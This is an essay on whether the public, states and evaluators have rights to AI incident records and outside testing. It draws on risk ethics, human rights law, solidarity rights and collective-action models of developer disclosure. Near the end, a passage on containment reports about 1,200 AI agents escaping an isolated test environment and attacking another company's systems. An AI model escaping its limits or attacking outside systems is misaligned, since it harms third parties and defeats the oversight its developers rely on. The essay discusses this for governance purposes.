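The philosopher McCarthy, who devised the chemical case, concludes that every imposition of risk infringes a right, but that sufficiently good reasons can justify it. Someone may take a drug from another person's stockpile to save his own life, for example, though this infringes the owner's right. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river would infringe a million rights, and making toast would infringe the neighbours' rights too. Critics complain that a right isn't worth much if someone's wish for toast can override it. Holm considers a duty to compensate people for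 every infringement and finds serious practical problems with it. If a death were priced at 10 million dollars, a one-in-ten-million risk would be worth 1 dollar, and a developer who imposed that risk on ten million people would have to make ten million separate payments.

Smith proposes that we sometimes need to judge a risk by normalcy instead of probability. On his account, an outcome is normal, roughly, if it would need no special explanation. The loaded revolver going off would need none, however many empty revolvers there were, whereas a sound toaster burning down the building would. A developer that ignores a flaw it has already seen at work looks more like the man with the revolver. Extended in this way, Smith's account could give each exposed person a complaint about known flaws, however small the odds of harm. It would help less with failures that nobody has seen yet, which are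 what outside evaluators look for.

### One expected death among ten million people

Suppose that a flaw gives each of ten million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1.

But an expected death is an average, and very different situations can have the same average. The table shows four such situations, including a last one in which one person bears the whole risk.

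| How the risk falls | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on each person | 1 in 10 million | About 63% |
| On exactly one person, whom nobody has identified | 1 in 10 million | 100% |
| On everyone at once, in a single disaster | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| On one person whom everyone can name | 100% for her, zero for the rest | 100% |

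The figure of 63% comes from subtracting the chance that everyone survives, (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37%, from 100%.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a natural theory for an individualist to apply here. Under this theory, an action is right only if we can justify it to each person, and we can't add different people's complaints together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains two ways to apply the theory to risk. In the ex ante approach, which Johann Frick developed in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), we compare people's complaints before anyone knows the outcome and discount each harm by its improbability. In the ex post approach, we consider how strong a complaint somebody will have afterwards.

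Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death zero, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the second, and Frick thinks we should therefore pick it for all of them. The ex post approach picks the first, because the second is almost certain to leave at least one child with a far worse complaint than a paralysed leg.

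A person with 40 years to live has about 21 million minutes left, so a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from the flaw shortens her life by about two minutes on average. Suppose that fixing the flaw would delay a useful service and take ten minutes from each of the ten million people. If we count all minutes equally, everyone gains by accepting the risk, and nobody has a complaint beforehand. Afterwards, someone may have lost 40 years so that other people could each save ten minutes. On the ex post approach, the service wronged her if it made such a loss likely enough.

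The ex ante reasoning is persuasive when the people at risk also use the service, but bystanders may get nothing in return. Even then, each bystander can complain only of losing two minutes of expected life. If fixing the flaw would take up one engineer's weekend, her complaint would be stronger than any single bystander's, so a strict ex ante view would leave the flaw in place. This would be true even if the flaw threatened a billion people and we expected 100 of them to die. That looks like a serious mistake. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that the ex ante view identifies important considerations even if it can't supply a whole ethics of risk, which seems about right.

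Rüger has a further objection. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between letting him kill Zeta, whose box is weak, and letting flying glass disfigure the other 25, which would reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and only 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view now favors letting one hostage die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter.

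His objection matters for incident data. Suppose the flaw will kill exactly one person and the developer's logs would reveal who she is. Each person's complaint is tiny until somebody reads the logs, and then one person's becomes overwhelming, so a developer could lighten its duties by not investigating. Frick has a partial answer, because he defends acting in ignorance by appealing to reasonable limits on the resources we must use to find out more, and reading one's own logs usually takes few. So even on his view, individuals may have a claim that the developer read its logs.

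The single disaster is difficult for both approaches. It gives each person the same two-minute complaint as the independent risks do, and it will almost certainly leave nobody with a complaint afterwards. But if it did happen, it would also destroy the institutions and shared projects of an entire population, a loss that the sum of two-minute losses doesn't include.

### Three human rights

Human rights law gives individuals some relevant claims, but they apply to frontier AI mostly by analogy. Human rights treaties bind states, so companies have enforceable duties mainly through national law. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) say that companies should respect human rights and investigate how they affect those rights, but the principles aren't binding.

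**Life.** In its General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private parties, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The court found a violation of the right to life, partly because the authorities had not told nearby residents about the danger. By analogy, a state that knew about a life-threatening flaw in an AI system might have to warn people and make the developer fix it. But those residents lived beside the tip, and someone facing a one-in-ten-million risk would find it much harder to show that she was personally threatened. In the 2024 Swiss climate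 case, the same court refused to hear the individual applicants' complaints but heard an association's.

**The benefits of science.** The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. General Comment 25 (2020), by the UN committee monitoring the covenant, interprets this right as covering information about the risks and benefits of science and technology. It asks states to take precautions against unacceptable harm even where the science is uncertain. It also discusses AI, and says states should impose a legal duty of human rights due diligence on private actors, especially large technology companies. Of the three rights, this comes closest to supporting evaluation access, because a state could require independent testing as part of due diligence. But it doesn't give any particular person or evaluator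 a right to test a company's model.

**Information about hazardous substances.** In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), people who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory complained that the authorities had not told them about its dangers. The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated their right to private and family life by not giving them information they needed to assess the risk of staying. Başkut Tuncak, then the UN's special rapporteur on hazardous substances, argued in 2015 that states must make sure such information exists and that people can get and use it. Companies would have to study the hazards of their products and disclose what they find. This right fits incident data best, since it concerns facts that people near a danger lack but those responsible for it have. However, an AI model isn't a toxic substance, and it isn't obvious who is "near" a system that operates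 over the internet.

Gaps in treaty membership also limit the first two rights. The United States has ratified the covenant that protects life but not the one that covers science, and China has done the reverse. Neither country belongs to the European court's system.

### What individual rights leave uncovered

Individual rights can cover quite a lot. The direct victims of an incident and their families can demand its record, and people near a known danger have a good claim to a warning. Individual rights are harder to apply to near misses that threatened nobody in particular, and to the reporting systems and outside tests that have to exist before anyone can know who is at risk.

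Morauta's theory could extend individual rights even to these. But ten million people would then each have a right to the same record. One might want every technical detail published tomorrow, while another might fear copycat attacks and prefer a summary in six months. The developer can't publish the details for one and withhold them from the other. If each person could insist on her own terms, whoever demanded the most would decide for everybody. Peter Jones makes a related point about national self-determination. If only one citizen had a right that the nation govern itself, he would have a right over his compatriots' lives that they lacked.

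The individualist can reply that each person has a right only to a fair decision that considers everyone's interests. That is plausible, but then nobody would have a personal right to any particular form of disclosure, and someone would still have to choose one on behalf of all ten million. Canadian law has a category that may fit better. *Public Environmental Rights* describes public rights as legally enforceable rights that belong to the public at large rather than to an individual or a community, and distinguishes them from rights that the government owns. The Supreme Court of Canada has suggested that some public rights may oblige the Crown to manage natural resources for the public much as a trustee would. A similar right to incident data could leave the injured person's own claims intact while treating the timing and detail of publication as matters for the whole public.

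## What does solidarity add to the claim?

The Crown can act for Canadians to uphold a public right, but nobody can do the same for everyone an AI system might harm, since those people may live in any country. People who want duties to cross borders often appeal to solidarity. The word can mean a virtue, a way of acting together or a legal right, and these support quite different conclusions.

### A virtue, a joint project and a right

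*Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, Pope John Paul II's 1987 encyclical, calls solidarity a virtue, "a firm and persevering determination to commit oneself to the common good". An engineer shows this virtue if she persuades her company to warn its rivals about a flaw, even though the warning will embarrass the company. The rivals may be grateful, but they had no right to demand the warning.

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni gives a more demanding account in *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015). On his view, people act in solidarity when, roughly:

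1. They share the goal of overcoming some significant adversity.
2. Each intends to do his or her part in a way that fits with what the others do.
3. Each is committed to the goal, and to not bypassing the others' wills in pursuing it.
4. Each is disposed to share the others' fate in ways that matter to the goal.

Strikers are a clear example of solidarity. They agree on who will picket and when, they persuade rather than trick one another, and those with savings help those who can't pay the rent. Drivers in a traffic jam also share a goal, but they aren't in solidarity because they aren't acting together.

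Acting together can create obligations. In an example by Margaret Gilbert, two people are walking together when one strides ahead without a word. The other is entitled to complain, though she wouldn't be if a stranger who happened to be walking beside her did the same. Similarly, a striker who secretly goes back to work wrongs the other strikers.

The people exposed to an AI system's risks are more like the drivers. Ten million strangers may share an interest in the record of a failed break-in, but they have no project in common. Sangiovanni's theory therefore can't replace Raz's in explaining why a developer would owe them the record. It is more useful for working out what developers or states owe one another once they start cooperating.

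In law, a solidarity right is a right to a good that states and others can secure only by acting together. The right's holders don't have to act together, but states must recognise the right before it has legal force.

### Who could owe what to whom?

Suppose five developers each discover one serious flaw a year. Telling the other four costs a developer $1 million and saves each of them $400,000. If all five report, each spends $1 million and saves $1.6 million, a net gain of $600,000. But a developer that reads the others' reports and keeps its own flaw secret gains the full $1.6 million. Before any agreement, this developer may merely be selfish. Once the five have agreed to exchange reports and begun to rely on them, a developer that withholds its report wrongs the other four, and they can demand it.

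The public isn't a party to that agreement. If publishing a report cost its developer a further 800,000 dollars in lost business and saved the public 5 million, each developer would end up 200,000 dollars worse off than if nobody had reported anything. The five developers would have good reason to keep the reports among themselves. Solidarity inside a profession can harm outsiders, as when doctors cover up a colleague's mistake.

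States could make a similar agreement to warn one another about dangerous systems, and a state that accepted such warnings for years while hiding its own incidents would wrong its partners. Governments are mostly still talking. IPS's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and presented a new scientific panel's first report there. Talks like these may lead to a joint project, but a state can attend them without committing to share the others' fate.

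Solidarity between rich and poor countries usually means aid. A UN advisory body has recommended a global fund for AI "to put a floor under the AI divide", according to a 2025 United Nations report on financing. Poorer countries could receive money, computing power or training from such a fund without having a right to any of it.

A stronger argument starts from what poorer countries already contribute. Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity, points out in *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (2024) that the global South provides minerals and energy that AI infrastructure needs, while the global North drafts most AI ethics principles. Sangiovanni argued in *Solidarity in the European Union* (2013) that states which jointly produce important goods owe one another a fair return. If that applies here, a country that supplies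 minerals for data centres might be entitled to warnings about the AI systems they run. A critic could reply that buyers have already paid for the minerals. That reply is weaker where the country also bears risks from those systems, because the price of a mineral doesn't normally include compensation for a cyberattack.

### From Vasak to the draft declaration

In 1977 Karel Vasak, a jurist at UNESCO, described a third generation of human rights. The first consisted of civil and political rights, such as free speech, and the second of economic, social and cultural rights, such as education. The third consisted of "rights of solidarity", including rights to development, peace and a healthy environment. Vasak later matched the three generations with liberty, equality and fraternity. He thought solidarity rights required the combined efforts of individuals, states, and other public and private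 bodies.

Reducing risk from AI fits this description well, because one careless developer can undo the work of several careful ones. A single incident record does not, since the developer that holds it can publish it alone. Vasak's idea therefore helps more with international arrangements, such as a common reporting format and a place to send warnings, than with the record itself.

In 2017, the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, received a draft declaration on a right to international solidarity from Virginia Dandan, then the Independent Expert. Her successor, Obiora Okafor, revised the text and defended it at length (Okafor (2023), in *Revised draft declaration on human rights and international solidarity*). Article 4 of his draft defines the right as one

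> to participate meaningfully in, contribute to and enjoy a social and international order

in which people can realise all human rights. Under Article 5, the right belongs to all individuals and peoples, who may claim it alone or with others and "without jurisdictional limitation".

Under Article 6, states must respect, protect and fulfil the right. International organisations and non-state actors, a term broad enough to include AI companies, must respect it. Non-state actors must also provide transparent and accessible ways for civil society and other groups to present "solidarity demands" and get a response. A campaign group could use these to ask a developer for the record of the failed break-in, but the draft doesn't oblige the developer to hand it over. Article 7 is closer to evaluation, because states would agree to assess the actual and potential human rights risks of their own policies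 and of the non-state actors they are in a position to regulate. They could hardly assess a frontier developer without seeing some of its evidence.

The Council hasn't adopted the declaration. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organisations, had listed June 2026 as the date for presenting a final text. Instead, in a resolution at the session that ended in July, the Council asked the Independent Expert to consult on the draft from September 2026 to April 2027 and aim to submit it to the sixty-fifth session, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026). The resolution, which passed by 29 votes to 16 with 1 abstention, also renewed the expert's mandate for three years.

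That was an unusual amount of opposition. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) records that the Council voted on only 3 of the session's 28 resolutions and adopted the rest by consensus. The Council renewed six other thematic mandates without a vote, including those on education and extreme poverty. Even the 29 states in favour voted for an expert to do more work on the right, which falls short of accepting it. If they adopt the declaration, it will not be legally binding.

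The European Union's members on the Council opposed the mandate. Their explanation, released by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *HRC62*, says that human rights belong to individuals and that states have the duty to uphold them. The members fear that a separate right to solidarity would dilute individual rights and shift accountability away from states. A year earlier, EEAS's *EU Explanation of Vote* had made the legal objection more bluntly, denying that the right had any basis in international law.

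Other solidarity rights have found wider support. In 2024, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the right to development by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations. About 14% of the states that took part voted against it, compared with 35% in the Council's vote on the solidarity mandate. The comparison is rough because the bodies have different members, but the right to solidarity seems to be among the harder ones to agree on.

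### The UN report on AI and solidarity

Bailliet's 2024 report for the General Assembly is mainly about bias and exclusion, for example in welfare fraud detection, predictive policing and asylum decisions. Its central idea, "AI international solidarity by design", requires institutions to involve the people their systems affect at every stage, from planning to use. Bailliet also wants institutions to consider indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are still affected by it.

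Her recommendations, which she wants adopted within five years, fall into four groups:

- **For states, companies and civil society together:** continuous human rights impact assessments with direct input from civil society, independent external audits, and independent complaint procedures. When someone alleges discrimination or another violation by an AI system, the institution or company should bear the burden of proof.
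- **For companies:** consultations in several languages, grants to help people from the global South take part, environmental risk assessments, and rapid response teams with the authority to act on complaints.
- **For civil society:** continued reporting of examples of algorithmic discrimination to the UN, governments and developers. Unions should press for workers to have a say in the design and risk assessment of AI.
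- **For the UN:** a platform where civil society groups can exchange ideas and discuss AI policy with developers and officials, and a fund for language models in all languages.

Bailliet never asks developers to let outside evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, or to share records of security breaches and near misses. The audits come closest, but their stated purpose is to find bias in training, algorithms and decisions. Civil society's examples of discrimination are a kind of incident data, but the public provides them to developers, and most of the information the public lacks would have to come from developers. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The United Nations Independent Expert on Human Rights and International Solidarity* (2026) summarises a report she published in April 2026, which deals with peace.

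Bailliet's reasons for outside bias audits, if sound, seem to justify outside audits for dangerous capabilities too. She supports audits partly because people who suffer discrimination often can't produce evidence linking it to an AI system. Someone who loses their savings in an AI-enabled cyberattack has the same problem. Bailliet also insists on counting indirect stakeholders, a group that would include bystanders to such an attack.

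The extension works less well for publication. Bailliet asks for "full transparency", including about training. Telling a rejected applicant how a system scored her may help her appeal and seldom helps anyone do harm, but a full account of how a model broke into a server might help someone carry out a similar attack. The argument from solidarity therefore supports giving independent evaluators access more clearly than it supports publishing the information to everyone.

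### Data solidarity

In *Data Solidarity* (2022), Barbara Prainsack and colleagues propose a way to draw such distinctions for health data. They think privacy law relies too heavily on individual consent and the type of data, since the same data can serve a good purpose or a bad one. They would judge each use by its public value and risk. Roughly, a use has public value if it is likely to benefit many people or society as a whole without seriously harming anyone. In their view, regulators should make valuable, low-risk uses easier and forbid high-risk uses that offer little value. If a use is valuable but risky, they want the risk reduced first. They also think companies that profit from public data should share the gains.

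Prainsack and colleagues didn't design these tests for AI incidents. Applied to the record of the failed break-in, they might give these results:

| Use of the record | Public value | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a summary of what failed and how to prevent it | High | Low | Make it easier |
| Sharing the full technical log | High | High | Remove dangerous details or limit who can read it |
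| Using the record to improve a security product for sale | Modest | Low | Allow it, but share some of the profit |
| Publishing a user's private messages from the log | Low | High | Forbid it |

The last row helps with a problem for collective rights. When we simply added up ten million people's 50-cent interests, the total outweighed the ruin of one user's career. Data solidarity avoids this result, because a use that seriously harms someone doesn't pass the test of public value just by giving many others a small benefit.

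A developer could abuse the risk test by counting its own embarrassment as a risk. The framework grew out of concern for patients and others whose data somebody else wants to use, whereas an incident record is largely evidence about the company that keeps it. Treating a company's lost sales as equivalent to a patient's exposure would let the companies with the worst records disclose the least. Lost sales are still a cost, and they may affect who should pay for disclosure.

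Prainsack and her co-authors also want support for people harmed by data use, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law. A similar fund, paid for by developers, could help victims of AI incidents who can't trace the harm to a particular model. Bailliet discusses other versions of data solidarity, including Mercedes Bunz and Photini Vrikki's call for publicly held datasets. A public incident database would be a natural counterpart to these. Still, all of these are proposals for good policy, and people don't gain a claim to a record just because publishing it would score well.

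### Pathogens for vaccines

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization. Companies in rich countries could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits that come from them.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, with at least half of that donated and the rest at affordable prices. The Assembly left the detailed rules to an annex, which it wanted to consider in May 2026. The agreement opens for signature only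 after the Assembly adopts that annex.

An AI version might exchange incident records for fixes, warnings and help with testing. Like a virus sample, an incident record can reveal a danger early but can also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Indonesia had samples that the manufacturers needed, but most countries have no frontier developer and so have few internal records to trade. The companies that hold those records usually make the fixes as well. Poorer countries may have more bargaining power over failures that appear in local use. Bailliet notes that language models tend to work less well in non-Western languages, and safeguards could also fail in those languages without the developer noticing. Developers would then have reason to offer warnings or access to tests in exchange for reports from those countries.

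The pathogen bargain is solidarity in Sangiovanni's sense more than Vasak's. Participants do their part and can demand that others do theirs, but a country with no samples to offer would have a weak position in a pure exchange. The agreement reduces this unfairness by distributing the WHO's share by public health need. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or the countries least able to protect themselves would get the least information.

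### Are solidarity rights too vague?

Philip Alston, an international lawyer, asked in 1982 whether solidarity rights would develop human rights law or merely obscure it. In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), he proposed quality control for new rights. Among other things, a new right should reflect an important social value, be able to attract very wide agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties.

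Okafor admits that the right to solidarity is vaguer than the rights to food or free expression, but he replies that accepted rights are vague too. The right to a fair trial consists of many narrower rights, and courts have worked out much of its content case by case. He thinks the right to solidarity can become specific in the same way. For example, it could require states to share COVID-19 vaccines, and it could protect people who help migrants in distress, such as the French farmer Cédric Herrou.

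The Herrou example supports less than Okafor needs. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that the principle of fraternity implies a freedom to help others for humanitarian reasons. In Hohfeld's terms, this gave Herrou a permission to help migrants but gave them no claim to his help. An equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who warned the public about a danger, but would not require her employer to say anything.

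The comparison with fair trials is also imperfect. A defendant knows that the state trying her owes her a fair trial, and courts can fill in the details, but the draft declaration gives no way to determine which developer must disclose which near miss, or to whom. A narrower right could meet Alston's standard, such as a right to have developers report serious incidents to an independent body that can warn the countries at risk. Solidarity would be one reason for that right, but most of the right's precise content would have to come from elsewhere.

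Okafor handles the demand for wide agreement less convincingly. He reasonably argues that a few powerful states shouldn't be able to block a right that most of the world supports. But he assigns 99% of the world's population to the states in favour and about 10% to those against, and these figures can't both be right. His broader point, that ideas about human rights change, is better supported. The European Convention on Human Rights contained almost no economic and social rights when states adopted it in 1950, and Europe added many later.

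### Who holds the right, and could governments abuse it?

Another common objection is that solidarity rights have no clear holders. When the United Kingdom voted against a resolution on the right to peace in 2019, it complained in *UN Human Rights Council 41* that there was no agreement on who would hold the right or who would owe it. The draft declaration names individuals and peoples as holders, but it doesn't explain what happens when they disagree, for example about whether to keep an incident secret. Its list of duty-bearers also doesn't settle how much each must do, and this kind of gap leads Onora O'Neill to doubt whether such rights can be claimed.

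Jack Donnelly's *In Search of the Unicorn* (1985) attacked the right to development, perhaps the best known of Vasak's solidarity rights, and warned that repressive governments could use it to excuse violations of the rights people already had. A government could similarly demand access to advanced AI models in its people's name and then use them to spy on those people. It might also cite sovereignty to refuse outside inspection of its own systems.

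Okafor's draft offers some protection against this. States have duties under the right but don't hold it themselves, and Article 10 denies everyone, including states, any right to act with the aim of violating human rights. But peoples usually speak at the UN through their governments. The draft also opposes economic sanctions and similar measures that are "inappropriately or too broadly targeted", and a government could cite that language against export controls on AI chips, whether or not the controls made its people safer.

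Public incident data is harder to abuse in this way than a transfer of technology. If a developer publishes a summary of a serious failure, a government can't easily keep the benefit for itself, and its critics can read the summary too. Confidential reports to governments don't have this advantage. Donnelly's objection is therefore stronger against a state's right to receive information than against a public right to see it.

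Okafor also accuses some opponents of inconsistency. Many of them accept a responsibility to protect people in other countries from atrocities, even by military intervention in some cases. He asks how the world can be enough of a community for that but not for sharing vaccines. Opponents could answer that mass killing is a special case, and that a duty to stop it doesn't imply a general duty of aid. But a warning costs much less than sending troops or vaccines. A government that would send troops to stop a massacre abroad has little excuse for not telling foreigners about an AI flaw that could kill them, at least when the warning wouldn't help an attacker.

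## Who owes the duty when no one can supply the good alone?

A government that knows about a dangerous flaw can pass on a warning alone. Lowering catastrophic risk is harder because it depends on what every frontier developer does and what several governments allow. People who claim a right to lower risk need to know who owes it to them.

### O'Neill's objection

In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill contrasts rights to be left alone with rights to goods and services. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so a victim of torture knows who wronged her even in a country without courts. But someone has to grow and deliver food, and not everyone can owe every hungry person a meal. Until an institution assigns that work, a hungry person can't identify anyone who has wronged her by failing to feed her. O'Neill concludes that such a right is incomplete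 because it lacks claimability, meaning an identifiable duty-bearer from whom its holder can claim it.

Passing a law solves only part of the problem, because it gives people a duty-bearer only where the law applies. The right then seems to come from the law rather than being one that all human beings already had. Naming a duty-bearer that can't do the job doesn't help either. O'Neill (2004) argues in *Global justice* that obligations must be feasible for whoever has to carry them out. She also doubts that "the international community" can secure rights if it lacks the power to do so, and looks for agents of justice beyond states. Frontier developers would be obvious candidates.

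Her objection is a bigger problem for some shared AI safety goods than for others. The public knows whom to ask for the record of the failed break-in, and each frontier model's developer can give evaluators access. But no particular party is responsible for building a system that collects incident data from every developer, or for lowering catastrophic risk.

Raz replies that we can know a right exists before knowing who owes what. We may know that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents, the town or the state must provide it, and the right is then a reason to assign the duty. John Tasioulas defends a similar view against O'Neill, and treats deciding who does what as a further task. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, also appeals to the "dynamic quality" of rights in arguing against using "human rights" for weighty considerations that aren't rights.

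Philosophers disagree about this. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments*, sides with O'Neill, while Capriati (2011), in *Human Rights*, argues that all of us bear the positive duties. Raz seems right that a right can exist before anyone has allocated its duties, since otherwise a legislature could take away people's rights by declining to assign the duties. But O'Neill is right that the holder can't do much with the right until the duties are allocated. She can complain only to whoever has the power to allocate them, which within one country is usually the legislature. No equivalent body exists for developers in several countries, so somebody would have to create one.

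### Duties to get organised

Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. In one of her cases, subway passengers watch a man attack another passenger, whom they could easily save by acting together. Held thinks they are responsible as a group if they do nothing, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In another case, a building collapses on a man and the passers-by disagree about how to free him. They may not be responsible for failing to carry out the right plan, since nobody knew which it was, but they may be responsible for not forming a group that could choose one.

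Other philosophers accept that people can have duties of this kind but disagree about who holds them. Bill Wringe thinks even humanity as a whole can have an obligation, though it isn't an agent. Everyone holds the obligation together, and individuals have to respond to it. Stephanie Collins denies that an unorganised group can have a duty, because it has no way of making decisions. On her view, each member has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and the organised group then acquires the duty to act. Anne Schwenkenbecher, whose position lies between these, thinks several people can hold a duty jointly, without forming a new agent, if they can do together what none of them can do alone. She finds this more plausible for small groups than for humanity.

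These differences would matter if four of five developers tried to set up a common system for reporting incidents and the fifth refused. Wringe could say that the five had a collective obligation and failed to meet it. Collins could say that four of them did their duty and one didn't, which gives the public a much clearer target for its complaint. Wringe's view also faces Preda's objection that people can't jointly hold a right against themselves. If everyone exposed to AI risk holds the right and humanity owes the duty, the holders and the duty-bearers are largely the same people.

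All four philosophers were thinking mainly about individuals, often strangers with little time to act. Frontier developers are few, already know one another and have permanent staff. If passers-by can have a duty to organise themselves at a collapsed building, then presumably five companies with months to prepare can have one too. On Collins's account, each company would have to propose a reporting system or respond seriously to someone else's, and be ready to hand over some authority to the body that runs it.

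### Why nobody discloses first

Suppose that the five developers from the earlier example haven't yet agreed to exchange reports. To simplify the figures, suppose also that each has one near miss a year. Disclosing it means a loss of 3 for that developer, in staff time and embarrassment, and a benefit of 1 for every developer, including the one that discloses, which gets outside help with the fix. The table shows a developer's net gain, depending on how many of the others disclose.

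| Other developers that disclose | Gain from disclosing | Gain from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Staying silent is better by 2 in every row, so a developer that cares only about its own gain never discloses. But if all five disclose, each receives 5, pays 3 and gains 2, whereas if nobody does, each gains nothing. The same problem arises whenever

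b < c < n × b,

where b is what one disclosure is worth to each developer, c is its cost and n is the number of developers. Here, 3 lies between 1 and 5.

Any four developers could profit without the fifth. Each would receive 4 and pay 3, for a gain of 1, while the fifth would gain 4 for doing nothing. So all five have a reason to hold out and hope the others go ahead.

Repeating the exchange every year helps if the others can punish secrecy. Suppose that they all stop sharing for good once they catch somebody concealing a near miss. Let p be the chance that the exchange could continue for another year, and q the chance that the others detect a concealment. An honest developer can expect to gain 2/(1 − p) in total, and a secretive one 4/(1 − p(1 − q)). Honesty pays at least as well when

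p ≥ 1/(1 + q).

Developers will keep sharing near misses voluntarily if the arrangement has a 50% chance of lasting another year and they always detect each other's concealment, but that chance has to be at least 80% if they detect only a quarter of concealed near misses. Near misses are easy to hide because nobody outside the company was hurt. Outside evaluators who can see a developer's logs would find flaws themselves and also make voluntary sharing more stable, because they could catch concealment that other developers would miss.

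The table leaves out benefits to the public. If each disclosure were also worth 10 to people outside the five companies, the case for a duty would be stronger, but the developer's incentives would stay the same. The silence of the other four would also be a weak excuse, because a developer can supply its part of the good without them. If it discloses alone, it loses 2, but the other developers gain 4 between them and the public gains 10.

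A developer has a better excuse for not being the only one to stop building more capable models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands signed its letter, but no developer paused. By July 2026, some OpenAI researchers were also calling for coordination, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

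### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Disclosure and pausing differ because contributions to them combine in different ways. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an imaginary island whose residents each maintain the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its least careful resident makes it. In other cases, only the best attempt counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Limiting climate change depends on total emissions cuts, eradicating smallpox depended on the last country where the disease survived, and one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

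If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n contributors, the amount of the good is

- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ when total effort matters,
- min(x₁, …, xₙ) when the weakest contributor decides,
- max(x₁, …, xₙ) when the best single effort decides.

Suppose that four developers each put in 5 units of effort and a fifth puts in 1.

| What decides the outcome | Amount of the good | If the weakest adds 1 | If one of the others adds 1 |
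|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Weakest contributor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best single effort | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Incident data depend mostly on total effort. Every record adds something, and a pattern that is invisible in 5 records may be obvious in 50. But one developer's records can't replace those that another withholds, whereas a tonne of carbon saved by one country can offset a tonne emitted by another. The duty to disclose therefore falls on every developer that has records, and no developer can fulfil it for the others by disclosing more.

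**Containment** means keeping an AI system within the limits its developer has set, and it is closer to the sea wall. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment at Anthropic or Google would not have prevented this. The comparison isn't exact, because weak containment matters less for a less capable model than for a leading one. But among models of similar power, the least careful developer largely determines the danger.

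Free-riding is less tempting here. Suppose that improving containment by one level costs a developer 1 unit, and that everyone gains 3 units when the lowest level among them rises by one. If all five start at the same level and a developer knows that the other four will improve, it gains 2 units on balance by joining them and nothing by refusing. It therefore needs assurance that they will improve. If the fifth developer is already a level behind and can't afford to catch up, any one of the others would gain 3 units by paying the 1 unit on its behalf. The stronger developers then have a duty to help the weakest as well as look after their own systems, and helping would also be in their interest.

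Safety research often depends on the best single effort. Blomquist and colleagues noted that one successful team may be enough for formal verification. The duty to attempt a breakthrough would then fall mainly on the few groups able to make one. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions tend to fall further short in such cases than when the outcome depends on the weakest contribution, because everyone else can wait for one group to succeed. Others may therefore owe money or computing power instead of research of their own. But a better safeguard, once found, keeps people safe only if almost all developers install it.

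### Cause, benefit and capacity

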